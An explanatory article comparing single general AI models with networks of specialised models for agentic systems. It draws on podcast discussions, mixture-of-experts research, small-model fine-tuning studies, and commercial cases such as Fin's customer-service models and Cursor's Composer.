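# One general model or a network of specialised models: how agentic AI systems may be built

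## The choice between one general model and many specialised ones

In an agentic AI system, a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, instead of answering a single question. Companies use such systems for programming, customer service and research, and some researchers expect them eventually to do the work of a whole firm. Developers can give all the work to one large general model, which handles almost any task in words, images or code. Or they can divide the work among several models, some of them smaller and trained for one narrow job, and have a program or another model coordinate them. The choice affects what the system costs, how often it fails and how easily people can check it.

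In the March 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, Dwarkesh Patel asked two AI researchers whether an AI that does the work of a firm would be many copies of a model talking to one another, or one model that uses more computation when the task demands it. Douglas had worked on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic. Patel suspected it would be one model, for two reasons. First, a company employs separate engineers for front-end and back-end code because no one person can hold all of it in mind, but a model with a long enough context can read all of it and so doesn't need to specialise. Second, models were already general. People used the same GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for different kinds of work.

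Douglas expected separate agents, at least in the near term, because people will want isolated components that they can trust, instruct and improve, a reason that has little to do with capability. Douglas thought a company that is one giant black box would not work at first but might later, though "we probably don't want to do it that way". Bricken added that each agent can be a smaller model that costs less to run, and that developers can fine-tune it, or train it further, to do its own task well.

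Douglas then qualified Bricken's claim. If models gain adaptive compute, so that they use more computation on hard problems and less on easy ones, the distinction between small and large models may become less important. Long context may also make fine-tuning less important, because a developer could specialise a model by putting material in its context. Douglas was describing a possible future, and granted that model sizes and fine-tuning were both very important in 2024.

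### Basic terms

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. Two programs that run the same weights are running copies of one model, even if their instructions are very different. The model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It makes one pass through its layers to produce each new token, and each pass allows only a fixed amount of computation. A model that reasons at length before it answers makes more passes and so puts more computation into the problem, which is why adaptive compute today mostly means writing more tokens.

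The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of tools. Information about the current job has to be in this text, since the weights hold only what the model learned in training. Developers can therefore fit a general model to a job in two ways. They can put the relevant material into the context, which leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only as long as the text stays there, or they can change the weights by *fine-tuning*. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A *specialised model* is one that developers trained for a narrow range of tasks, either by fine-tuning or from the start.

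An *agent* is a model in a loop. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind a widely used test of software repair, describes a very small one called mini-SWE-agent, whose main component has fewer than 100 lines of code. The program keeps a single history, which it sends to the model, and the model replies with a command. The program runs the command and adds both the command and its output to the end of the history, leaving earlier entries unchanged. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps.

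When several agents share a job, the *orchestrator* divides the work and assigns a part to each *subagent*. Each subagent has its own context, so it starts with what the orchestrator passes on and has to find out the rest.

### Two questions, four combinations

Patel's question, which compared one model with several copies of a model, was about how many separate contexts a system has. Bricken answered in terms of small, fine-tuned models, which concerns how many different sets of weights the system has. A designer can choose these two numbers independently.

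| | One context | Several contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **One set of weights** | A single agent with one running history | A manager agent with child copies |
| **Several sets of weights** | Different models taking turns on one conversation | A network of fine-tuned specialists |

The mini-SWE-agent, when it runs on a single model, is a plain case of one model in one context.

*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, uses copies of the agent with separate contexts. A manager Devin breaks a large task into pieces, starts child Devins to work on them and coordinates their progress. Cognition had to fix several faults to make this coherent. For example, managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and agents acted as though their children shared their context. Changing the children's weights would not by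 itself supply the information missing from each context.

Different models can also share one context. SWE-bench changed a single line of mini-SWE-agent so that at every step the program picked at random between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4, both reading the same history. On 50 software problems the pair solved 39, while GPT-5 alone solved 32 and Sonnet 4 alone solved 33. XBOW, a security-testing company, calls this arrangement an alloy and suggests that it might help because different kinds of ideas come easily to different models. If a problem takes five good ideas, three that come easily to one model and two that come easily to the other, the models may solve it by taking turns when neither could alone.

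Most people who argue against one general model have a network of specialists in mind. Fin, which sells an AI agent for customer service, runs nine models, each for one stage of a customer's query. One identifies the language, another summarises the problem, others search the company's help pages and rank the results, another writes the answer, and another chooses whether to hand the conversation to a person. The summariser has 14 billion weights, and some of the classifiers use much lighter designs. Most of these models are stages in a pipeline and do not choose actions in a loop, so they are not agents in the sense above. Even this clear commercial case of specialisation is therefore only partly a network of agents.

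The boundaries between the four are somewhat blurred. According to *LRAgent* (2026), developers who use several models often make them by fine-tuning one underlying model for different roles, so the sets of weights may differ only slightly. *MoRAgent* (2025) splits a single agent into a reasoner, an executor and a summariser, which take turns within one run and each have their own LoRA add-ons. A system can also use several models that are all general rather than specialised, such as GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.

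### Why a result for one combination may not hold for another

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, a single agent can produce the same result as a team of agents that all run the same model. Such agents differ only in their instructions, their tools and their place in the workflow, so one agent can play each role in turn within a single conversation, with the instructions for the next role inserted at each step. This works if the model sees the same text at each step as the separate agents would have seen, tools behave predictably, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tool results, and any randomness in the output is the same in both cases. The single agent should also need less computation, because the model can keep its intermediate calculations for text it has already read (the *KV cache*), whereas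 separate agents would each process that text afresh.

The experiments roughly support this. With GPT-4o mini and workflows from an automatic designer called AFlow, the single conversation scored 91.1 on a coding test, against 90.1 for separate agents. On a test of competition mathematics it scored slightly lower, 53.8 against 55.6. On HotpotQA, where answers require facts from more than one document, it scored 68.4 against 72.1, but reduced the estimated cost from $1.44 to $0.53. For most purposes that saving is worth the lower score, though the single conversation did not quite match the separate agents on this test.

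This argument cannot settle the question for a team of different models, because it depends on every step calling the same model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* states this limit. In its one trial of a mixed team, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku together scored 85.5 on a reading test, which was better than the teams using only GPT-4o mini but below the 87.5 scored by the best team using only Haiku. The trial covered a single automatic design with two small general models, so it is weak evidence against mixed systems and no evidence about fine-tuned specialists.

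Even with the same weights, the value of a separate context depends on the task. Yan reports that when a second agent reviews code written by Devin, it finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best if the two agents share no context beforehand, even when both run the same model. A reviewer with a clean context has no hours of accumulated text to carry and must reason from the code, without the user's possibly mistaken instructions. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so the size of the advantage is unknown, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on specialised weights.

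In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite comparison, keeping the workflow fixed and varying the weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a reward for correct results, to train two agents on mathematics, a solver and a verifier. The agents either shared one set of weights or had separate ones. Averaged over six tests, separate weights scored higher with models of 4 billion parameters (61.1% against 59.0%), but shared weights scored higher with models of 8 billion (62.3% against 60.7%).

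In a second task, answering questions with the help of a search tool, whether separate or shared weights did better depended on the training method. Under a standard algorithm, 7-billion-parameter agents scored 28.0% with separate weights and 41.5% with shared weights, because the system with separate weights learned to stop calling its search agent. Under the more stable method that Feng and colleagues propose, separate weights scored slightly higher, 43.8% to 42.5%.

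Results for one pair of models may not carry over to another. In SWE-bench's tests, only GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, whose individual scores were close, did better together than either model alone. GPT-5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 of the 50 problems, which was between their individual scores. GPT-5 mini with the smaller GPT-5 nano solved 20, while GPT-5 mini alone solved 32. Fifty problems is a small sample, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 also beat both single-model scores on the full set of 500 when they strictly alternated.

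Cognition's experience supports the same conclusion. It let a small, fast model query a stronger one when a problem looked difficult, but the results were disappointing because the small model was poor at identifying when to send a query and what to include in it. Pairing Claude and GPT models of similar strength produced real gains on the hardest problems. Both cases favour combining models of similar strength, which differs from Bricken's suggestion of using small, cheap parts.

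### Mixture-of-experts models are single models

One popular design sounds like a network of specialists and is not one. In an ordinary, "dense" model every token passes through all the weights. A *mixture-of-experts* model has a number of parallel sub-networks, the "experts", in each of many layers, typically between 8 and 128 of them, and sends each token through only a few. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the mechanism. At each such layer the token is represented by a list of numbers, *x*. A small learned router computes a score for every expert from *x*, converts the scores into probabilities *g*, and keeps the few experts with the highest. The layer's output is the sum of what those experts return, each weighted by its probability:

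*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) · *Eᵢ*(*x*), over the selected experts *i*.

The next such layer repeats the procedure with its own router and experts. Training adjusts all the layers together as one network. An expert in such a model takes in and outputs numbers, so nobody can give it a customer's complaint or ask it for a plan. In the table's terms, a mixture-of-experts model counts as one set of weights.

The experts divide text by subject only loosely. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predict when it is active and grouped them by meaning. If each expert had one subject, all 20 would fall into one group. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 expected by chance. The researchers suggest that developers cause some of this scatter by the way they train the models. Training usually rewards the router for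 spreading tokens evenly, so a batch of similar text has to go to many experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reviews earlier studies that also found only a weak match between routing and human subject areas.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that individual neurons, the smallest units of computation, specialise by domain, but that this specialisation does not follow the boundaries between experts. The most important neurons for one sample of, say, medical text overlapped by 58–74% with those for another sample from the same domain, but by only 15–24% with those for a different domain. These neurons are scattered across experts that serve several domains. Experts do, however, receive more text from domains whose important neurons they hold in unusually large numbers.

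Mixture-of-experts models can use as little as 2–15% of their weights on each token, so a large general model need not cost as much to run as its size suggests. This saving somewhat weakens the economic case for small models, and it does not require dividing the work among agents.

### What each side has to assume

Patel interviewed Douglas and Bricken again in May 2025, by which time both were at Anthropic. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas leaned further towards one model, claiming to be "a bit of an end-to-end maxi", and expected the distinction between big and small models to disappear eventually. Many robotics companies run a fast model for movement beneath a slower one for planning, which Douglas attributed to the need for speed and to those companies' inability to train the large model themselves. Douglas also recalled that fine-tuning had made a dramatic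 difference to models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but that GPT-4, after much broader training, generalised better than smaller fine-tuned models.

In 2024 Douglas blamed the weakness of agents on unreliability over many steps, but a year later thought that missing context and the scope of tasks were more to blame. Bricken still blamed unreliability. Bricken also predicted that people would soon launch 100 agents at a time and that the hard part would be checking the results. On whether long context will replace fine-tuning, Douglas called it an open question whether text notes are enough to fit a model to a particular user or whether its weights have to change.

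The case for one general model rests on these premises:

- On each narrow job, the general model does as well as a model trained for that job, or nearly enough that the difference does not matter.
- It can spend little on easy steps, so that using it for everything is affordable.
- It can take in the information that the whole job requires and use it well, and reading about a task can do most of what fine-tuning does.
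- People can check and correct it adequately without separate parts to inspect.

The case for a network of specialised models needs a different set:

- Small specialised models are good enough for most of the steps, as researchers at NVIDIA argued in a 2025 position paper.
- The savings in running them exceed the cost of training them, replacing them as general models improve, and sending each request to the right one.
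- The work divides into parts that lose little when one model hands over to the next, and errors do not pile up along the way.
- The boundaries between parts give people real control over the whole.
- Developers can improve the parts jointly, whether by tracing a bad result to the part that caused it or by training all of them on the final outcome.

The arrangement that Patel first described, a firm made of copies of one model, has requirements from both lists. It needs work that divides well and a model that is good at every job, but it doesn't need small models or fine-tuning.

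## Whether small specialised models are good enough

The case for a network of specialists starts from the claim that a small model trained for one step of a job does that step about as well as a large general model would. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest argument for this claim in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They count a language model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough there to serve one user. In 2025, that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights).

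Their argument about capability has three premises:

- An agent uses a narrow slice of what its model can do. Long instructions, a fixed set of tools and the surrounding software confine the model to a few kinds of request, often with a single permitted output format.
- Agents break complex work into simple calls, so each call needs little general understanding.
- Developers can fine-tune a small model on one kind of call until it is as reliable as the job requires.

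Belcak and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion than their paper's title suggests. They expect systems to use small models for most calls by default, and large ones where a job needs general reasoning or open conversation. They also argue that small models are cheaper, which is a separate question from whether they are good enough.

Belcak and colleagues cite published test results as evidence of what small models can do. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code. Salesforce trained xLAM-2-8B to call tools, and it surpassed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at that task. The xLAM result shows a small specialised model beating larger general ones, but most of the models they cite are small general models tested on general tasks. Belcak and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on an agent's own calls and compare it with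 the model that had been making them.

The argument originated at NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for this design. Belcak and colleagues cite two NVIDIA products, Dynamo for data centres and ChatRTX for personal computers, as ways to run small models, and two NVIDIA model families as evidence that small models are capable. The company also sells the chips that run large models, so it has a commercial interest in both approaches.

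### Converting an existing agent

Belcak and colleagues set out a procedure for moving an agent from a large model to small ones:

1. Log every call the agent makes to its model, apart from conversation with the user, including the prompt, the output and the contents of any tool calls.
2. Remove personal and other sensitive data. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model.
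3. Group similar calls automatically to find recurring tasks, such as recognising what a user wants or summarising one type of document.
4. Choose one or more candidate small models for each task, considering their abilities, test results, licences and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each candidate on the examples for its task. Developers can also use distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one's outputs.
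6. Retrain the small models, and the router that directs calls to them, as new data arrive.

The procedure makes good use of logs that agents produce anyway, since each logged call is a training example for the task that call performs. A developer can also keep only the examples from jobs that succeeded. However, the procedure has no separate step for testing a small model against the large one before making the switch.

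In an appendix, Belcak and colleagues estimate what share of model calls specialised small models could take over in three open-source agents. Their estimates are 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with agents in roles such as architect and engineer, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for, without actually replacing any calls. They judged that all three agents would still need large models for harder work, such as designing software, reasoning over several steps and recovering from unexpected errors.

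### How many of the calls are simple

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing test, run on a home-automation system called Wactorz. The system calls a language model for five tasks: sorting a request into one of four categories, classifying requests about managing the home, turning a command into device actions, planning an automation, and writing the Python code for it. The researchers tried nine models on each task, using 280 cases drawn up for a real household and a real office. They did not fine-tune any of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, to the nearest whole number, for six of the nine models. The Gemma and Qwen models ran locally, and the Claude models ran through Anthropic's service.

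| Model | Sort request | Classify request | Control devices | Plan | Write code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 |

The premise that calls are simple holds well for sorting and classifying, where models of about 4 billion parameters matched or nearly matched Sonnet 5. It holds less well for planning and code. The best local model overall, Gemma 4 26B, was statistically level with both Claude models on everything except writing code, but it is well above the 10-billion-parameter mark. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion parameters on each token, so it runs fast for its size, but all its parameters still have to fit in memory.

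Two models can also be "statistically level" without being equally good. In the device-control test, Sonnet 5 got five cases right that Gemma 4 26B got wrong, and there were no cases of the reverse. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time, so the test could not rule out chance, though a small real difference seems likely.

The smaller models also failed in ways that an average score does not show. Some test requests named a device that the building did not have, and the right response was to do nothing. Gemma 4 E2B issued a command in 87.2% of these cases. Qwen3.5 0.8B never made this mistake, but only because it returned the same empty answer to all 116 device requests. Software that accepts only valid device names would not have solved the problem, because 53 of the 70 mistaken commands named a real device that the user had not asked for.

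Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the system live in one of the buildings, where one person judged 46 requests. The system succeeded in 40 cases when it used Sonnet 5 for everything, 39 when it used Sonnet 5 only for planning and code, and 36 when it used only local models. This evidence is weak because there was only one judge, who knew which setup was running. NVIDIA also supported the research with hardware. Still, the result fits the moderate conclusion of Belcak and colleagues that agents should use small or mid-sized models for routine calls and a large one for the rest. It does not confirm their percentages, because the share of routine calls differs between agents.

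In the live run, several requests that should have needed new code never reached the code-writing step, because Wactorz matched them to a ready-made recipe. When a call is simple and repetitive enough, ordinary software may be a better replacement than a small model.

Unlike most jobs, a home-automation product also has a fixed list of functions. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to classify such images would be easy. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task needs yet another model, while a human worker learns each task on the job. In Patel's account, people do many tasks a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge, and the tasks change from day to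 day. If so, the premise that the work is narrow and repetitive fits today's agent products better than it fits the work of a firm.

### Whether training closes the gap

*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, tests the claim that fine-tuning brings a small model level with a large one. It does so on a task that many agents perform, choosing which tools a request requires. Some collections hold more than ten thousand tools, too many to describe in a model's context. The model therefore first splits the request into substeps. A conventional search program then finds up to 15 candidate tools for each substep, and the same model picks one.

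They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, in two stages. A much larger general model, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick with 402 billion parameters, wrote worked examples for the small models to imitate. Reinforcement learning followed, with a separate reward for each of the model's two jobs. For picking a tool, the reward was 1 for the right one and 0 otherwise. For splitting the request it was

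*R* = 2*PC* / (*P* + *C*).

Here *P* is the share of substeps that lead the search program to a tool the request needs. *C* measures how well the substeps cover the needed tools. Each needed tool scores 1 if it comes first in the search results, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 if it is missing, and *C* is the average score. Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three substeps. One substep finds a needed tool in first place, another finds the other tool in second place, and the last finds neither. Then *P* is 2/3, *C* is 3/4 and the reward is about 0.71. A model can't raise its reward just by listing more substeps, because each useless one lowers *P*.

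The training set contained 21,361 requests from ToolBench, a public collection. The table shows the percentage of requests that the 8-billion-parameter model and Maverick answered correctly. An answer counted as correct only if the chosen set of tools matched the answer key exactly. Maverick was given instructions and a few examples, and its figure for each test comes from the procedure that worked best for it.

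| Test | Qwen3 8B, untrained | Qwen3 8B, trained | Maverick, best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (trained on this) | 20.5 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench G2 | 11.2 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla | 8.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT | 53.4 | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench | 55.3 | 72.8 | 80.6 |

Even the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 37.6% on ToolBench G3 after training, and the 4-billion model reached 40.3%. This strongly supports the premise for a single narrow call. The trained models also did well on collections of tools that were not in their training data, which answers part of Patel's objection. But they scored lower than Maverick on TaskBench, where a request needs several tools from an unfamiliar field. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues infer that splitting up a request requires some knowledge of the field.

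The only large model in the study was Maverick, which dates from April 2025, 18 months before the study, even though earlier work gave this task to Claude or ChatGPT. Qwen3 is also from 2025, so the small and large models were contemporaries, but the scores don't show how the best general models of late 2026 would do.

The answer key may also favour the small models. Maverick helped to filter it by removing tools that a request did not clearly call for, and the small models were then trained on thousands of answers filtered in the same way. Some of their advantage on ToolBench may therefore come from learning which tools the filtering tends to keep. The results on Gorilla and CRAFT, whose tools come from elsewhere, suggest that much of the gain is real skill.

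Much smaller specialised models can also work if the environment they act in is small enough. In *ZeroHero* (2026), language agents with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from demonstrations by models of up to 30 billion parameters. The agents completed tasks of several steps, and in some cases succeeded more often than the larger models.

On longer and more open-ended work, training has closed much less of the gap. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studies tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard test, the best systems solved 87.4% of tasks and the strongest small models 28.8%. The paper also compares Qwen3.5-9B, a version of it trained for terminal work called Tmax-9B, and GLM-5.2, a leading large model with public weights. On an easier set of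 100 tasks, the base model solved 42.0%, the specialist 55.1% and the large model 72.8%, so specialisation closed a little over two fifths of the gap between the base model and the large one. On Terminal-Bench, the three scores were 21.6%, 31.5% and 62.3%, so it closed about a quarter.

Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise a correct solution as well as find one. Given 32 attempts at each task in the easier set, Tmax-9B solved 84.0% at least once, against 92.0% for GLM-5.2, so many of its failures were due to chance. But an agent also has to know which attempt worked. When each model had to pick the best of 32 attempts made by Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B picked a success for 55.4% of tasks and GLM-5.2 for 64.6%. Perfect choices would have given 85.0%. Tmax-9B also overestimated its own chance of success by 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for GLM-5.2. A small model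 that misjudges its own work is likely to judge poorly when to ask a stronger one for help, a problem Cognition had with its small coding model.

These tasks are whole jobs, whereas Belcak and colleagues have single calls in mind, so a supporter could fairly reply that nobody should give such a job to one small model. But then something else has to divide the job into simple calls, and doing this well seems to need a strong model or a careful human designer. A small model that nearly matches a large one on each call may also do much worse on the whole job, because, as *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) points out, a small difference in the reliability of each step becomes a large difference over a whole task.

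It is less clear that each job needs its own model. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, to call tools. Models trained on a mixture of datasets got results close to those of models trained on a single dataset, and they also performed well on datasets they had not trained on. For tool calling, one small model trained on moderately varied data may do nearly as well as several narrowly trained ones.

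### Two specialised models in commercial use

Fin's customer-service agent is one of the clearest cases of a company replacing a general model with its own. Until early 2026, the agent wrote its answers with general models, initially versions of GPT and later Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* describes moving nearly all English chats and emails to Apex 1.0, a model trained on the company's support conversations. At one large customer in the games industry, the share of issues resolved without a human rose from 68% to 75% after the switch.

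That jump was large partly because Sonnet 4.0 was an old model. Apex 1.0's lead over newer models was narrower. According to company figures given to VentureBeat, it resolved 73.1% of issues, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1% and Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Fin has since added a model for queries that take several steps under a client's rules, such as its refund policy, and reports 15% more confirmed resolutions than with Anthropic's Sonnet 5. All of these figures come from the maker, which had strong reasons to publish favourable results.

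Fin's explanation is that general models are "over-serving the market for specific use cases". In its view, they are already more intelligent than customer service requires, and more intelligence helps less than training on what makes a good support conversation, such as tact and knowing when to hand over to a person. The figures are consistent with this. If customer service gets little harder over time, a specialised model can keep up with general models for longer than it could in a field like mathematics, where there is always a harder problem.

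Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer coding models from Kimi K2.5, an open general model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. The model was first trained further on code to improve its knowledge, and then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks. In the second phase it worked inside a copy of Cursor's own software, with the same tools that customers' agents have.

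*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports test results from the firm Artificial Analysis for Cursor's model Composer 2.5. The model scored 63 on an index of coding tasks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and GPT-5.5 (65), but cost far less per task. The two general models reached those scores at high reasoning settings and scored below Composer 2.5 at lower settings.

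The training raised scores on Cursor's own benchmark from 31.9% for Kimi K2.5 to 52.2% for Composer 2 and 63.2% for Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5 came within two points of Opus 4.7's best score. By July 2026, a newer general model, Anthropic's Fable 5, had already reached 72.9%, but it cost $18.02 a task, compared with $0.55 for Composer.

Composer is a large specialised model, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion on each token. Its success is evidence for specialisation, but almost no evidence that a model which fits on a laptop is good enough. Belcak and colleagues propose small size and narrow training together, but developers can choose them separately.

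### General models that overtook specialists

The usual objection to small specialists comes from *scaling laws*, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size and training. On this view, a large model will do better than a small one of the same generation on every language task, however narrow. A related hypothesis is that large models may hold a shared internal representation, a "semantic hub", that lets them use what they have learned in one language or field in another, and that small models may lack room for it.

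Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling-law studies leave out task-specific fine-tuning and compare models of a single architecture, although small models may do better with a different one. They add that a semantic hub is useful only for complex inputs, and that a well-designed agent will already have broken these into simpler ones. They also expect small models to catch up by reasoning longer at little cost. The tool-selection results support the reply about fine-tuning. The reply about longer reasoning faces a difficulty, because Suvarna and colleagues found that more attempts help only if something can tell which of them succeeded. Developers can also fine-tune large models, as Cursor did, so fine-tuning is not an advantage unique to small ones.

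Evidence from the past few years supports the objection more strongly than theory does. In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about half financial documents and half general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Two weeks earlier OpenAI had released GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news, but BloombergGPT was better at identifying names of people and companies.

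GPT-4 was a stronger model in general than BloombergGPT, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. It does show how quickly a better general model can erase the benefit of an expensive specialised one. But BloombergGPT specialised in the whole field of finance, which is much broader than a single task. Small models fine-tuned for one task, such as classifying headlines, still beat GPT-4 at that task.

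OpenAI described a similar reversal between its own models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, it trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming. It also designed a procedure by hand in which this model, o1-ioi, wrote thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by behaviour and chose which to submit. o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. The later model o3, without a procedure made for the contest, scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal, on the same problems and with the same limit of 50 submissions for each. It had learned by itself to write simple, slow programs to check its fast ones.

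Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2024. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. A year later DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, kept to the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session, and solved five of the six problems for 35 points. An experimental general reasoning model from OpenAI also scored 35.

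The general models overtook the specialists partly because they were trained on the same subjects. DeepMind trained that version of Gemini with extra data on theorem proving and solved problems, and gave it advice on Olympiad mathematics in its instructions. OpenAI also trained o3 heavily on programming problems. Both models kept their other abilities, and they no longer needed the extra components built for a single contest, such as the translation into Lean and the hand-made procedure for choosing programs.

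These cases concern hard problems at the edge of what AI could do at the time, where extra general ability helps most. None concerns a small model making thousands of identical calls a day. For a network of specialists, the risk is therefore greatest in the hardest parts, such as planning and code, and smallest in steps like detecting a customer's language.

### Distilling specialists into one general model

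Developers can train specialised models first and then combine them into a single general model. The Chinese company DeepSeek described doing this in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025). It used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist from the same base model for each of six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. The specialists then produced worked answers, and DeepSeek trained the final model on all of these answers.

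According to DeepSeek, the model trained on these answers was only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's area, and a further round of reinforcement learning on all areas together removed the difference. If that holds generally, there is less reason to expect better performance from keeping the specialists separate in use. Training them separately was useful because each could learn from rewards suited to its subject, but the customer receives one set of weights. The combined model is very large, so the result doesn't show whether a model with 8 billion parameters could absorb six specialists without loss.

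Something like this happened to Composer, a leading specialised model in spring 2026 that was used to develop a broader one. Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* reports that SpaceXAI and Cursor used Composer 2.5 to develop Grok 4.5, which they also trained on scientific problems, research papers and other office work. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the company still presented it mainly as a tool for coding and agentic work. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor itself became Grok Build at the end of November.

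Patel describes a more ambitious version proposed by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and learn from them, and a central model would periodically absorb what they had all learned. This would address Patel's complaint about building a training process for each small task, because the agents would learn as they worked. It depends on models being able to learn on the job, an ability Patel expected to take another five to ten years to reach human level.

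Another design keeps the specialists separate but puts them inside one agent. Small models learn new skills easily but can forget old ones in the process, which makes it hard to train every skill into the same weights. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026), an agent has several LoRA add-ons, each trained for a different skill, and can switch between them during a task. It learned when to switch from a single 103-token example in its instructions. The agent did better than both a single add-on trained on all the tasks and an agent that called specialised subagents. The tasks were artificial, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. But the result suggests that a small system can keep the benefits of specialised weights without losing context by handing work to another agent.

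### Specialising by instructions and files

A company can also give a general model written material about a job without changing its weights. Anthropic introduced a standard format for this, called Agent Skills, in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, and often other documents and small programs. It might cover how to fill in a certain form or follow a company's accounting rules. The agent starts with only the name and a short description of each skill in its context. It opens the instructions if a task seems to call for them, and the other files only as it needs them. An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills available while most of them take up almost no context.

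This gives one general model many of the practical features of a team of specialists. Staff who know the job can write a skill without training a model, correct it the same day, and keep using it when they change models. Skills suit the kind of local knowledge in Patel's laboratory example, provided someone can put it into words.

The benefit of written guidance depends on the model using it. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested skills, which are files of written instructions for agents, across many fields. Skills written by people raised agents' average success rate by about 16 percentage points, although performance on some tasks fell. Skills that the models wrote for themselves did not help on average. Small models with good skills could match larger ones without them, so instructions help both specialised and general models.

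In the home-automation study, prompt instructions were not enough for Gemma 4 26B. Wactorz has its own rules for writing agents, some of which contradict common Python habits, and its prompt for writing code lists the rules with correct and incorrect examples. Sonnet 5 followed them in every test case. Gemma was given the same prompt, and most of its errors were on functions that depart from those habits, though it did as well as the Claude models on several functions that resemble ordinary Python. Fine-tuning might close this gap, since the rules are few and stable and the system produces examples of them every day, but Kasnesis and colleagues did not try it.

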